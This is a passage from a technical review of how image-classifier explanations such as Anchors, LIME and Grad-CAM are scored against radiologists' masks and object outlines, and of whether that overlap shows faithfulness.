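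### Superpixels that cross the marked boundary

Superpixels also limit the score that any rule can reach. If a lesion fills a quarter of one superpixel and touches no other, no rule can have an IoU with the lesion above 1/4. Small lesions are common in medicine. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine* attributes the relatively low specificity of LIME's maps to the use of whole superpixels.

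This also happens in ordinary photographs. In *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, Keak (2026) divided a photograph of a golden retriever into 30 segments, some of which contained parts of both the dog and the road. With 100 segments, the dog's ears, eyes and mouth were in separate pieces. With 200, the pieces were so small that Keak found them hard to relate to a dog.

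To calculate the best possible IoU for an image, one ranks the superpixels by the share of their area that lies inside the mask, adds them from highest to lowest and records the IoU after each step. No rule can exceed the highest of these values. For example, suppose that superpixels 1 to 5 lie entirely on a marked dog, number 6 lies half on it and number 7 a quarter, and all are equally large. The IoU is 0.87 for the first five, 0.88 for the first six and 0.82 for all seven, so the best possible IoU is 0.88.

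Studies should report this ceiling next to the rule's own score. An IoU of 0.2 is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 0.25, but far from it if the ceiling is 0.9. The ceiling also helps when comparing segmentation algorithms. Schallner and colleagues found that LIME agreed least with marked regions when it used Quickshift. Without the ceiling, one can't tell whether Quickshift led LIME to choose worse segments or produced segments that fitted the marked regions badly.

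### Radiologists and heatmaps on chest X-rays

CheXlocalize (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference masks, and three others marked the same X-rays. The second group's IoU with the reference masks provided a human standard, which most studies of this kind lack. The heatmaps came from ensembles of 30 convolutional networks trained only on labels. The IoU comparison used only X-rays on which the finding was marked both in the reference and by the heatmap or second group being scored, so heatmaps didn't lose points for findings the networks had missed.

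Grad-CAM did best overall of the seven methods, but its average IoU was 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% below. The gap in IoU was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped. It also did badly on support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an IoU of 0.16, although the networks detected them very well.

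For two findings, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU with the reference than the second group of radiologists did. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its IoU was 128% higher. IoU can't exceed 1, so the radiologists' average was at most 0.44. On such findings, a low score for a rule could reflect disagreement among radiologists as much as a fault in the rule.

*SHAMSUL* (2023) reports similar comparisons for LIME, which is closer to Anchors because it uses superpixels. LIME's highest IoU on any X-ray was 0.38 for lung opacity and 0.48 for support devices. On the X-rays for which the network was most confident of these labels, the IoU was only 0.16 and 0.25. LIME tended to mark a larger area than the experts. Anchors would probably mark a smaller one, since it stops adding superpixels once the label is stable, so LIME's scores are a poor guide to how Anchors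 would score.

Newer studies still use similar measures. *MedicalPatchNet* compares Grad-CAM and two related methods with a network designed to be explainable through image patches, using IoU and hit rate on the CheXlocalize masks. *LEMON* compares superpixel scores with the ellipses from REFLACX. Both designs would need changes to include rules, because hit rate and averages over cut-offs require scores.

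### Radiologists' ratings of mammogram explanations

Experts can also rate explanations without drawing masks. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan trained a small convolutional network to separate benign from malignant tumours on mammograms. It classified 96% of 56 test images correctly. Two radiologists then rated LIME, RISE and SHAP explanations for ten images, five benign and five malignant, on a scale from 0 (completely different from their opinion) to 3 (complete agreement).

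| Method | First radiologist, total out of 30 | Second radiologist, total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 4 |
| RISE | 11 | 4 |
| SHAP | 6 | 7 |

No explanation received a 3. Both radiologists said that none of the explanations identified a whole tumour and that many irrelevant areas appeared alongside fragments of the right ones. RISE did best in the first radiologist's ratings, but the second gave SHAP the highest total, and the two gave the same score to just 17 of the 30 explanations. Rafferty and colleagues concluded that RISE did best, probably because it doesn't depend on superpixels, but ten images are too few to rank the methods when the experts differ this much.

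The methods also disagreed with each other. Rafferty and colleagues took the same number of top-ranked pixels from each method, and any two methods shared 22% to 28% of them on average. They assumed that the explanations were at fault because the network was so accurate. That doesn't follow, since a network can be accurate on a small test set for reasons a radiologist would reject.

The complaint that explanations mark only fragments of a region would probably apply to anchors too. An anchor that covered one corner of a tumour could be entirely correct, but a radiologist would still have to give it a low score for leaving out the rest.

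### The closest test of a rule

Studies that score Anchors itself against expert masks are hard to find and may not exist. The brain tumour study by Blake and colleagues comes closest, because it compares expert masks with binary regions that are each sufficient for the classifier's label. They used a ResNet50 and magnetic resonance images of 110 patients. They kept 1,252 images after excluding those without a tumour and 118 in which the network missed the tumour.

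Blake and colleagues compared the region from each method with the radiologist's outline. LIME and their own method, ReX, return regions directly. To get a region from the other methods, they showed the network only the highest-ranked pixels and added more until it classified the image as showing a tumour.

| Method | Average Dice coefficient | Average number of separate areas |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 | 1.5 |
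| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 9.1 |
| SHAP | 0.27 | 12.0 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| RISE | 0.10 | 2.6 |

ReX did best, but a Dice coefficient of 0.42 on a single image corresponds to an IoU of only 0.27. Some of its regions ended in a straight line that cut off the rest of the tumour. ReX places a square over the most important pixels and moves or resizes it until the visible part is enough for the classifier to give the label, so the final square can leave out part of the tumour. Anchors also stops once its region is enough for the label, which would lower its score for the same reason.

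LIME scored low for a different reason. It divided each image into about 40 segments, most of which were larger than the relevant brain structures. Anchors would have the same problem with these segments, so this result is more likely to apply to rules than the ranking of the methods is.

The network also affected the scores. When RISE hid about 10% of an image, the network still classified 77% of the copies as showing a tumour. With so little hidden, even the empty rule would have a precision of about 0.77, and a rule might pass the threshold with one or two superpixels far from the tumour. The network sometimes treated eyeballs as signs of cancer. A rule consisting only of an eyeball could then accurately describe the network's mistake and still have a Dice coefficient of 0.

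Blake and colleagues argue that because all the methods explain the same network, any conflict between them must come from the methods themselves. But two conflicting regions may both be correct, as with the two-route classifier.

### Agreement with experts as a goal

These comparisons directly measure agreement with experts, which is a form of plausibility. Agreement can be worth measuring even if it reveals nothing about faithfulness, because people's trust seems to depend on it. In a study by Schuessler and Weiß, participants gave regions marked by volunteers an average trust rating of 3.83, against 2.99 for regions from LIME. They expected each explanation to fit their intuition, though they didn't expect two explanations to overlap.

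Agreement matters most when the explanation is used for a practical task, such as directing a radiologist to a suspicious spot. If an explanation marks 12 separate areas and one contains the tumour, someone still has to check the other 11. Pixel precision is the right measure for this task, and a short rule could score well on it. If the task is to outline the whole tumour, pixel recall matters too, and a short rule is unsuitable. Blake and colleagues cite earlier work in which none of the heatmap methods located abnormalities as well as networks trained to outline them, so a hospital that needs outlines should probably use such a network.

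## Object outlines as a substitute for annotated evidence

Radiologists have marked the evidence in a few sets of medical images, but nobody has done this for most photographs. Many photographs are instead labelled with the object's location. PASCAL VOC and COCO, two datasets used to train object detectors, have boxes or masks around their objects, and ImageNet has boxes for many of its photographs. When no outline exists, a program can draw one. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen used an automatic segmenter to outline birds. They write that no established dataset of correct heatmaps exists, so researchers use proxies such as how well a heatmap locates the object.

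A test of this kind uses the object's outline as a substitute for the region the classifier used. The two regions are the same only if the classifier uses the whole object and nothing else. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It describes comparison with object boxes as a check on what a human annotator found salient, and recommends a second test that alters the image to find what matters to the classifier. Even this description overstates what the boxes show, because someone who draws a box around a dog records only its position, not which parts identify it.

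### Measures of overlap with an object

The simplest measure for a rule is the share of its area that lies inside the object, which is its pixel precision with the outline as the marked region. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the equivalent for heatmaps, the sum of the scores inside the object's box divided by the sum of all scores. This equals pixel precision if every pixel in a rule scores 1 and every other pixel scores 0.

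Localisation tests use intersection over union (IoU), usually with a pass mark of 0.5. The evaluator draws a box around the high-scoring part of a heatmap and compares it with the object's box. Using a box can mislead for rules. A rule that includes only a dog's nose and the tip of its tail covers very little of the dog, but the smallest box around both could match the dog's box almost exactly. Comparing the rule's own pixels with the object's mask is therefore better.

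The pointing game is the hit rate with an object outline as the marked region, so it doesn't work for rules either. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi had the same difficulty in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) because their method also returns regions without scores. They computed regions of four sizes for each image, added them, blurred the sum and took its highest point. One could do something similar with Anchors by running it at several precision thresholds and counting how often each superpixel appears. The result would describe a collection of rules, and a user who sees only one of them couldn't tell whether that rule pointed at the object.

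### Chance and the central box

In the invented photograph, a random superpixel falls on the dog 30% of the time, and a random pair falls entirely on it about 8% of the time. A pixel precision of 0.3 is no better than chance here, but it would be well above chance if the dog filled only 5% of the frame.

Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle, so a guess that ignores the classifier can do much better than a random one. *CAMERAS* (2021), which presents a heatmap method, reports that the image's centre point hits the object in 69.6% of pointing game cases on PASCAL VOC and 27.8% on COCO, with identical scores for the two networks compared. *There and Back Again* (2020) defines a harder subset of images, where the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. The centre point still scores 42.4% and 19.5% on that subset.

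A fixed central box is the equivalent baseline for regions. Suppose the box covers eight superpixels of the invented photograph, five of them on the dog. Its IoU with the dog is 5/9, or 0.56, which passes a threshold of 0.5. The rule {1, 2}, which contains only the dog's head, has an IoU of 1/3 and fails, even if the classifier uses exactly the head. A fairer baseline for this rule would be a central box the size of two superpixels, with both scored by pixel precision. A rule that does no better than this box might get its score because the photographer centered the object.

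*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) nevertheless defends the pointing game as a minimum requirement. It argues that the high scores of existing methods are evidence that classifiers mostly use the object, so a good new method should score about as well. It also concedes that the misses may be the most informative cases, since they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. The argument is weaker on PASCAL VOC, where always choosing the centre point is correct in more than two thirds of cases. Experiments that change the background provide more direct evidence of whether a classifier uses the object.

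### How much classifiers rely on the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, to make ImageNet-9. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, of the same class in one version and of a random class in another. Both versions contain the same artefacts of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy comes from the class of the background. Five networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds.

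Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained only on the nine classes relied on the background more, losing 13 to 22 points. One network trained on ImageNet-9 classified about 35% of the test images correctly in their original form but incorrectly once the object stood on a random background. An object outline would be a poor guide to the evidence in many of these images. The share is probably lower for networks trained on all of ImageNet, which lost fewer points. The study also found that some background could make a network misclassify 87.5% of the objects, but this figure describes the worst case and is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

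Newer networks still show the effect. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports ImageNet-9 results for DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on images without labels. The gap was 6.0 points for the medium-sized version and 5.3 for the large one. The paper's own classifier first selects the patches that seem to belong to the object, then classifies the image from those patches alone. Its gap was smaller, at 2.4 points, but not zero, perhaps because the selection step still uses the whole image.

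In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used masks to separate objects from backgrounds and filled the hole in each background with generated content. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points when the object stood on black, white or noise instead of its natural background. When only the background was visible, six representative networks still named the missing object correctly in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

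Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly unrelated classes. They measured how related two classes are by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognise them. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most related backgrounds to the least related. For a minority of backgrounds it rose instead, more often with indoor and other human settings than with natural ones. One transformer mislabelled some images even though many of their patches still contained evidence for the correct object.

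Reliance also varies by label. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared each result with the same objects on plain grey. The table gives the average change in accuracy for 20 ImageNet classifiers.

| Object | Least harmful background | Change in accuracy | Most harmful background | Change in accuracy |
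|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Snow or sea | +0.4 points | Building | −2.1 points |
| Train | Building | +1.3 points | Sea | −3.8 points |
| Cat | Concrete wall | −2.0 points | Grass | −23.9 points |
| Airplane | Clouds | −4.2 points | Building | −51.3 points |

An object outline therefore seems to be a better proxy for annotated evidence in images of dogs than in images of airplanes. But the classifiers in this test only had to distinguish between the eight kinds of object, and a network that has to distinguish a beagle from other breeds may depend more on the dog's surroundings.

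The airplane results also suggest that an anchor could include the background even when the classifier doesn't rely on it. The classifiers did slightly better on airplanes against grey than on airplanes against clouds, so they didn't need the sky. But if the altered copies include pasted pieces of buildings, the label may change often, and the search may have to keep parts of the original sky to prevent this. The rule would then have low pixel precision, although the airplane alone would have been enough on a plain background.

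Other results support using the outline as a proxy. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that all the networks it tested could recognise the target within the object's area in over 90% of ImageNet's validation images. In Agarwal and Nguyen's test with 1,000 bird photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 8.9% when a generative model replaced the bird with background. The object therefore probably supplies most of the evidence in most ImageNet photographs, and a rule that lies mainly on the background deserves a closer look. Neither result shows that the classifier uses the whole object, which a comparison based on IoU assumes.

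### Labels without an object to outline

Some labels refer to a whole scene rather than an object. A photograph labelled "kitchen" has no outline that separates the kitchen from the background. If an evaluator marks the whole picture, every rule has a pixel precision of 1, and IoU measures only how much of the picture the rule covers. If the evaluator marks the stove instead, the score depends on a guess about what makes a room a kitchen. Agarwal and Nguyen used ImageNet and Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, but ran their localisation test only on ImageNet.

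Textures and diseases that spread through an organ cause the same difficulty. A label such as "striped" may apply to every part of a picture of cloth, and an outline of both lungs would give full pixel precision to any rule whose region lies inside them, even if the classifier used other tissue. ImageNet consists mostly of objects, but it also includes classes such as "coral reef". Tests that keep or remove the rule's region are still possible for these labels because they need no outline.

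Another problem arises when the classifier is wrong. If it calls a husky a wolf, the rule explains the label "wolf", but the only outline in the annotation is the husky's. Agarwal and Nguyen avoided this by using only photographs that the network had classified correctly, but this also excluded the errors that a user may most want to understand.

### Segments that follow the object

An evaluator can raise a rule's IoU without changing the classifier or the search. The table compares three classifiers on the invented photograph, where superpixels 1 and 2 show the dog's head and 7 and 8 show lawn. Each classifier returns "dog" only if all the superpixels it relies on are visible. Anchors can use the original 20 superpixels or segments from a program that outlines whole objects and surfaces.

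| Superpixels the classifier relies on | Rule with 20 superpixels | IoU with the dog | Rule with object segments | IoU with the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (head) | {1, 2} | 1/3 | {dog} | 1 |
| 1 to 6 (whole dog) | {1 to 6} | 1 | {dog} | 1 |
| 7 and 8 (lawn) | {7, 8} | 0 | {lawn} | 0 |

For the classifier that uses only the head, IoU rises from 1/3 to 1 because the head no longer has a segment of its own. Coverage also rises, from 1/4 to 1/2, because the rule now has one condition instead of two. The explanation has improved by both measures, but it now includes four superpixels that the classifier ignores. A user could no longer tell this classifier from one that needs the whole dog.

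This is circular because the segmenter puts the object's outline into the explanation before the explanation is compared with that outline. If the same program also draws the reference mask, the object's segment matches it exactly by design. The test can still detect a classifier that relies on the lawn, but it measures only whether the search picked the right segment. Chance agreement is also much higher. If the segmenter divides the picture into a dog, a lawn, a fence, a path and some sky, a random one-segment rule has an IoU of 1 in a fifth of cases. With the original superpixels, no two-superpixel rule can exceed 1/3.

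DSEG-LIME, described in *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024), replaces LIME's usual superpixels with segments from SAM, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever it finds in a picture. Knab et al. note that such models tend to represent a known object as a single superpixel, and they consider this an advantage because LIME can then match the predicted object with one or a few segments. DSEG-LIME also drops segments smaller than 500 pixels and assigns the gaps to their neighbours, so a small printed code that a classifier used as a shortcut could disappear into a larger segment.

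Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works, and they evaluate intuitive appeal and fidelity separately. For appeal, they asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 images on a scale of 1 to 5. DSEG-LIME averaged 4.16, compared with 3.25 for the best of four conventional segmenters, and received the top rating in 60% of the comparisons. For fidelity, they altered 100 images and checked the classifier's label. The table compares DSEG-LIME with LIME on a similar number of SLIC superpixels.

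| Network | Label kept with only the explanation visible, DSEG / SLIC | Label kept on a perturbed background, DSEG / SLIC | Label changed when the explanation was removed, DSEG / SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 77 / 74 | 63 / 36 | 72 / 39 |
| ResNet-101 | 48 / 42 | 20 / 10 | 56 / 40 |
| ViT-384 | 37 / 27 | 43 / 21 | 82 / 74 |
| ConvNeXt | 46 / 43 | 44 / 31 | 67 / 64 |

DSEG-LIME did better in every comparison in the table, although a difference of three images out of 100 could be chance. Its largest advantage was on EfficientNetB4, in the test that removes the highlighted regions. This advantage probably comes partly from the segments themselves, because removing a whole dog removes everything on it that the classifier might use, while removing two SLIC superpixels may leave enough of the dog for the classifier to keep the label. DSEG-LIME also highlighted somewhat larger regions.

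None of these tests would detect the unused body in the invented example. The classifier keeps the label when shown only the region {dog} and changes it when that region is removed, as it does for {1, 2}. Detecting the unused body would require dividing the dog and testing its parts. DSEG-LIME can do this by splitting the most important segments into smaller ones and scoring them in a second round, but the main experiments used only the first round. Anchors could do the same by searching first with whole objects and then with the parts of any object in the rule. If the second search returned only the head, IoU would fall from 1 to 1/3 because the explanation was more exact.

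### LIME-G and the localisation test

LIME-G is Agarwal and Nguyen's version of LIME with a generative fill, and they made the same change to two other heatmap methods. To test localisation on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew a box around the part of each heatmap above a cut-off and compared it with ImageNet's object box. They counted an error if the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes was below 0.5. They chose the best cut-off for each method on 1,000 other photographs, so the object boxes influenced the heatmap regions as well as the scores.

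| Method | Localisation error | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch, grey | 41.9% | 0.200 |
| Sliding patch, generative fill | 39.0% | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 0.136 |
| LIME-G | 26.6% | 0.117 |
| Growing mask, blur | 24.4% | 0.153 |
| Growing mask, generative fill | 24.0% | 0.131 |

A box around the entire photograph had an error of 39.7%, or 38.6% according to the table's caption. It beat the grey sliding patch and roughly equalled the generative one. This error rate also means that ImageNet's box filled at least half the picture in about 60% of the photographs, so any method that highlights a large area can easily reach the pass mark of 0.5.

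LIME-G's advantage over LIME is about 30 photographs out of 2,000. The generative fill improved the localisation and deletion scores of all three methods, but the two scores rank the methods differently. The growing mask located objects better than LIME, but LIME had the better deletion score. Agarwal and Nguyen write that the growing mask with generative fill did best on deletion too, although LIME-G has the best deletion score in their own figures.

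In Agarwal and Nguyen's *Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, covering part of the image outside the object's box changed the probability by 0.09 on average with a grey patch and by 0.04 with generated content. Some of the background importance in the grey-patch heatmaps therefore came from the patch itself, and in this case better localisation probably did mean a more accurate heatmap. But the paper's supplement includes examples where the heatmap made with generated content had a lower IoU than the grey-patch one while picking out distinctive features of the object.

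The fill could also affect how much anchors overlap the object. The classifier labelled about a fifth of LIME's grey copies "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). An anchor search that used grey would count these copies as failures and might add superpixels to the rule until the classifier stopped giving those labels. If the extra superpixels lay on the object, the fill would raise the rule's IoU.

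No published study seems to have scored image rules from Anchors against object outlines. One reason may be that rules don't give each feature a score, which is why Sarpong and Commey treat Anchors as a borderline case in their survey of attribution methods. Pixel precision can be calculated without such scores, so the test would be easy to run on ImageNet photographs with masks. The test would have to compare each rule with random rules made from the same segments and with a central box of the same size.

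## Does overlap with an annotation show that an explanation is faithful?

The classifier doesn't appear in the formulas for pixel precision, pixel recall or IoU, so a high score is no evidence of faithfulness without further assumptions. Anyone who still takes high overlap as a sign of faithfulness seems to need three premises:

1. The marked region contains the evidence for the label.
2. The classifier uses that evidence.
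3. An explanation method that didn't track the classifier would be unlikely to name that region.

If all three premises are true, a rule inside the marked region is probably there because it reflects the classifier's behavior. The argument is probabilistic, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it, but each premise can be false often enough to weaken it.

### Four combinations of overlap and faithfulness

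Suppose a photograph shows a wolf standing in snow, and someone has outlined the wolf. One classifier labels the photograph "wolf" because of the animal's face, and another does so because of the snow, like the deliberately bad classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained. A rule explaining either classifier could name the face or the snow.

| What the classifier relies on | What the rule names | Pixel precision | Faithful |
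|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Face | 1 | Yes |
| Snow | Face | 1 | No |
| Snow | Snow | 0 | Yes |
| Face | Snow | 0 | No |

The face rule scores 1 for both classifiers. For the snow classifier, it would reassure a user even though the classifier will probably miss a wolf in a forest. Jacovi and Goldberg write that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. The snow rule for the snow classifier scores 0, yet it is the only rule in the table that would reveal the fault. A developer who chose explanation methods by overlap would discard the method that found the fault.

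Anchors can produce something close to the misleading face rule. If a classifier needs both the face and white ground, filling absent superpixels with their average colour leaves the snow white, just as it left the lawn green behind the dog. The search then returns only the face, with a pixel precision of 1. Anchors is less likely to return a snow rule for a classifier that relies on the face, because the label would change whenever a copy hid the face. It could still do so if the search tested too few copies, or if the software returns its best rule when none meets the threshold.

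### Whether the marked region contains the evidence

An annotation marks the evidence a person believes is important, but a classifier may use valid evidence elsewhere in the image. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) cite experiments by Makino and colleagues in which networks and human annotators considered different features of medical images important. Baniecki and colleagues regard this difference as desirable in many cases, because a network may use correlations that nobody knew about. A rule that included such a feature would score lower on overlap because the feature lies outside the annotated mask.

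The best reply is that the premise only requires the region to contain some of the evidence, and that we can test whether it does. If other experts can no longer identify a disease with the marked region covered, the region contained evidence for it. For ordinary objects, the bird photographs already provide such a test, since accuracy collapsed when a generative model replaced the bird with background.

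This reply is a stronger defence of pixel precision than of IoU, because IoU also penalises a rule for leaving out parts of the region that may contain no evidence. Marking a larger region makes the premise more likely to be true, but it also increases the chance of accidental overlap.

### Whether the classifier uses that evidence

Even a perfect annotation provides only what Camburu calls "ground-truth argumentation for solving the task at hand" (quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, 2023), but a network can reach the correct label for another reason.

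Backgrounds and printed characters often predict an image's label, so a classifier can be accurate without using the region that experts marked. A classifier that is right 95% of the time must use something that correlates with the label, but this supports overlap as a test of faithfulness only if nothing outside the marked region predicts the label.

A better defence of overlap is to test the classifier first. An evaluator can change the background or cover the marked region, and keep only the images on which the predicted label depends on that region. The premise that the classifier uses the region is then true of those images, at least for the fill that the evaluator used. The test also makes overlap less important, because it gives direct evidence about the classifier. But overlap can still add information, since covering a whole dog doesn't show which part of the dog mattered.

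### Networks tuned to move their heatmaps

Baniecki and colleagues showed that accuracy can't replace such a test. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, to detect 14 findings on chest X-rays from a large collection called CheXpert. They then trained it further on 668 X-rays from CheXlocalize, using the radiologists' masks. The additional training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left\|h(x)-M(x)\right\|^2.$$

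Here $h(x)$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap, rescaled from 0 to 1, and $M(x)$ is the mask, which is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside. The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises any difference between the heatmap and the mask. The weight $\alpha$ was 1. For another copy of the network, they inverted the masks, so training pushed the heatmap out of the marked region.

The table gives the results on separate X-rays from CheXlocalize. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. Enlarged cardiomediastinum is a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest, and atelectasis is a partial collapse of a lung.

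| Finding | Network | AUC | Hit rate of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Tuned towards the masks | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Tuned away from the masks | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Tuned towards the masks | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | Tuned away from the masks | 0.83 | 0.03 |

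The fairest comparison is between the two tuned networks, because both had the same extra training images. They were equally accurate on enlarged cardiomediastinum, but Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel was inside the mask on 93% of the X-rays for one network and on none for the other. An evaluator who had only one of these networks would conclude that Grad-CAM was excellent or useless, depending on which one it was. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that overlap primarily measures the quality of the model and explanation method together, not of the method alone.

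The size of the effect depends on the measure and the method. Hit rate uses a single pixel per image, so a small shift in the heatmap can change it completely. For atelectasis, tuning away from the masks lowered the average IoU by only 0.01, to 0.07.

Baniecki and colleagues also tuned three larger networks with four other heatmap methods. They took as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contained and calculated the share that fell inside it. The average difference in this share between networks tuned towards the masks and networks tuned away from them ranged from about zero to 0.24. It was largest for SmoothGrad on a Swin transformer, where the two networks had almost identical AUCs (0.724 and 0.723). For integrated gradients on a DenseNet, the AUC was 0.759 after tuning towards the masks but 0.605 after tuning away from them, so moving a heatmap can lower the AUC. They trained each network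 from only one random starting point.

### What the tuning changed

The tuning may have changed which parts of the X-ray the network used. If so, Grad-CAM could have been faithful to all three networks, and the hit rate of 0.00 would correctly reflect a network that relied on tissue outside the mask. Alternatively, the tuned networks may have used the same parts as before while only the heatmaps moved, in which case Grad-CAM would be unfaithful to at least one of them. Equal AUCs are consistent with both possibilities, and Baniecki and colleagues don't report a test that removes parts of the image, which could help decide between them.

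Earlier experiments show that a heatmap can probably change while the features a network relies on stay the same. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, used similar tuning on three ImageNet networks. They made the heatmaps highlight the border of every picture, and in another version they swapped the heatmaps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" on pictures containing both. The networks' accuracy fell by only about 2%. A network probably could not recognise elephants that well by relying on fire engines. Heo and colleagues warn that a developer could use such tuning to hide a classifier's reliance on race or sex from a regulator.

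For enlarged cardiomediastinum, a real change in the evidence is more believable, because the finding is about width and a network could judge the edge of the heart's shadow from the lung just outside the mask. One could test this by covering the marked region and comparing the two tuned networks. If both stopped detecting the finding equally often, both would depend on that region, and a heatmap that highlights the area outside it would be misleading. If only the network tuned towards the masks stopped detecting it, the networks probably used different evidence.

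These two kinds of change would affect Anchors differently. Grad-CAM uses signals inside the network, so two networks could give the same output for every possible picture and still have different Grad-CAM heatmaps. Anchors uses only labels, so every rule would have the same precision for both networks, and tuning that left all labels unchanged could not move an anchor. An attacker would have to change the labels of altered copies, as in the attack on LIME that Slack and colleagues described. If the tuning changed the evidence the network uses, a faithful anchor ought to move, and its overlap would change too. The broader conclusion of Baniecki and colleagues therefore applies to anchors, but their figures don't, because they tested no rules. Heo and colleagues also tested only methods that use a network's internal signals.

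### Annotations that an explainer can hit without the classifier

The remaining premise, that an explanation method that ignored the classifier would usually miss the marked region, is false for many datasets. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged all the masks from their training and validation X-rays into one picture and used it as the "explanation" for every test X-ray. This picture contains no information about the classifier or the particular patient. They compared it with eight heatmap methods by the area under the pixel precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

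| Source of the heatmap | Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image, was significantly better than the average mask on either dataset. Pneumonia appears in similar places in many patients, so knowing the usual place is enough for a fairly good score. An evaluator can measure this effect by reporting the score of an average mask or a central box, and can then credit a method only with its improvement over that baseline. But a method that beats the baseline may still get most of its score from position.

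### Explanations of networks with random weights

Another way to test the premise is to remove what the classifier has learned and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of an Inception v3 network with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output. After each step they computed new heatmaps and compared them with the originals. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random, so they can't have shown what the network had learned.

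Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. They noted that some heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier. That output could overlap well with an object whose edges are sharper than its background.

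In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied this test to a pneumonia network, randomising it step by step and measuring how well the heatmaps overlapped with boxes drawn by experts. The overlap fell sharply for Grad-CAM but not for the other four methods, which included XRAI. For those four, a good overlap score was therefore not evidence that the heatmap depended on what the network had learned.

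In the longer study by the same group, XRAI's heatmaps after full randomisation were still more similar to the originals than heatmaps of two different X-rays usually are, which the study counts as a failure. Yet their overlap with the annotations was significantly higher for trained networks than for random ones on both datasets. XRAI apparently followed the classifier to some extent, while much of the heatmap came from the image itself. Guided Backpropagation passed the study's similarity criterion but had failed in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, so whether a method passes also depends on the threshold chosen.

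### Disputes about the randomisation test

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected to how an earlier paper by Adebayo's group compared heatmaps. In that paper, integrated gradients seemed insensitive to the weights of a network for handwritten digits. But the comparison ignored the signs of the scores, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. With a black reference image, integrated gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero, so heatmaps from any two networks agree on most of the image. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports the same fall, but adds that the heatmaps still looked alike to a person. An overlap measure that ignores signs would also fail to detect the change.

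Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, a random network may respond mainly to the object, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight it both before and after training. They therefore paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random network, so it passed the test it had failed on ordinary images.

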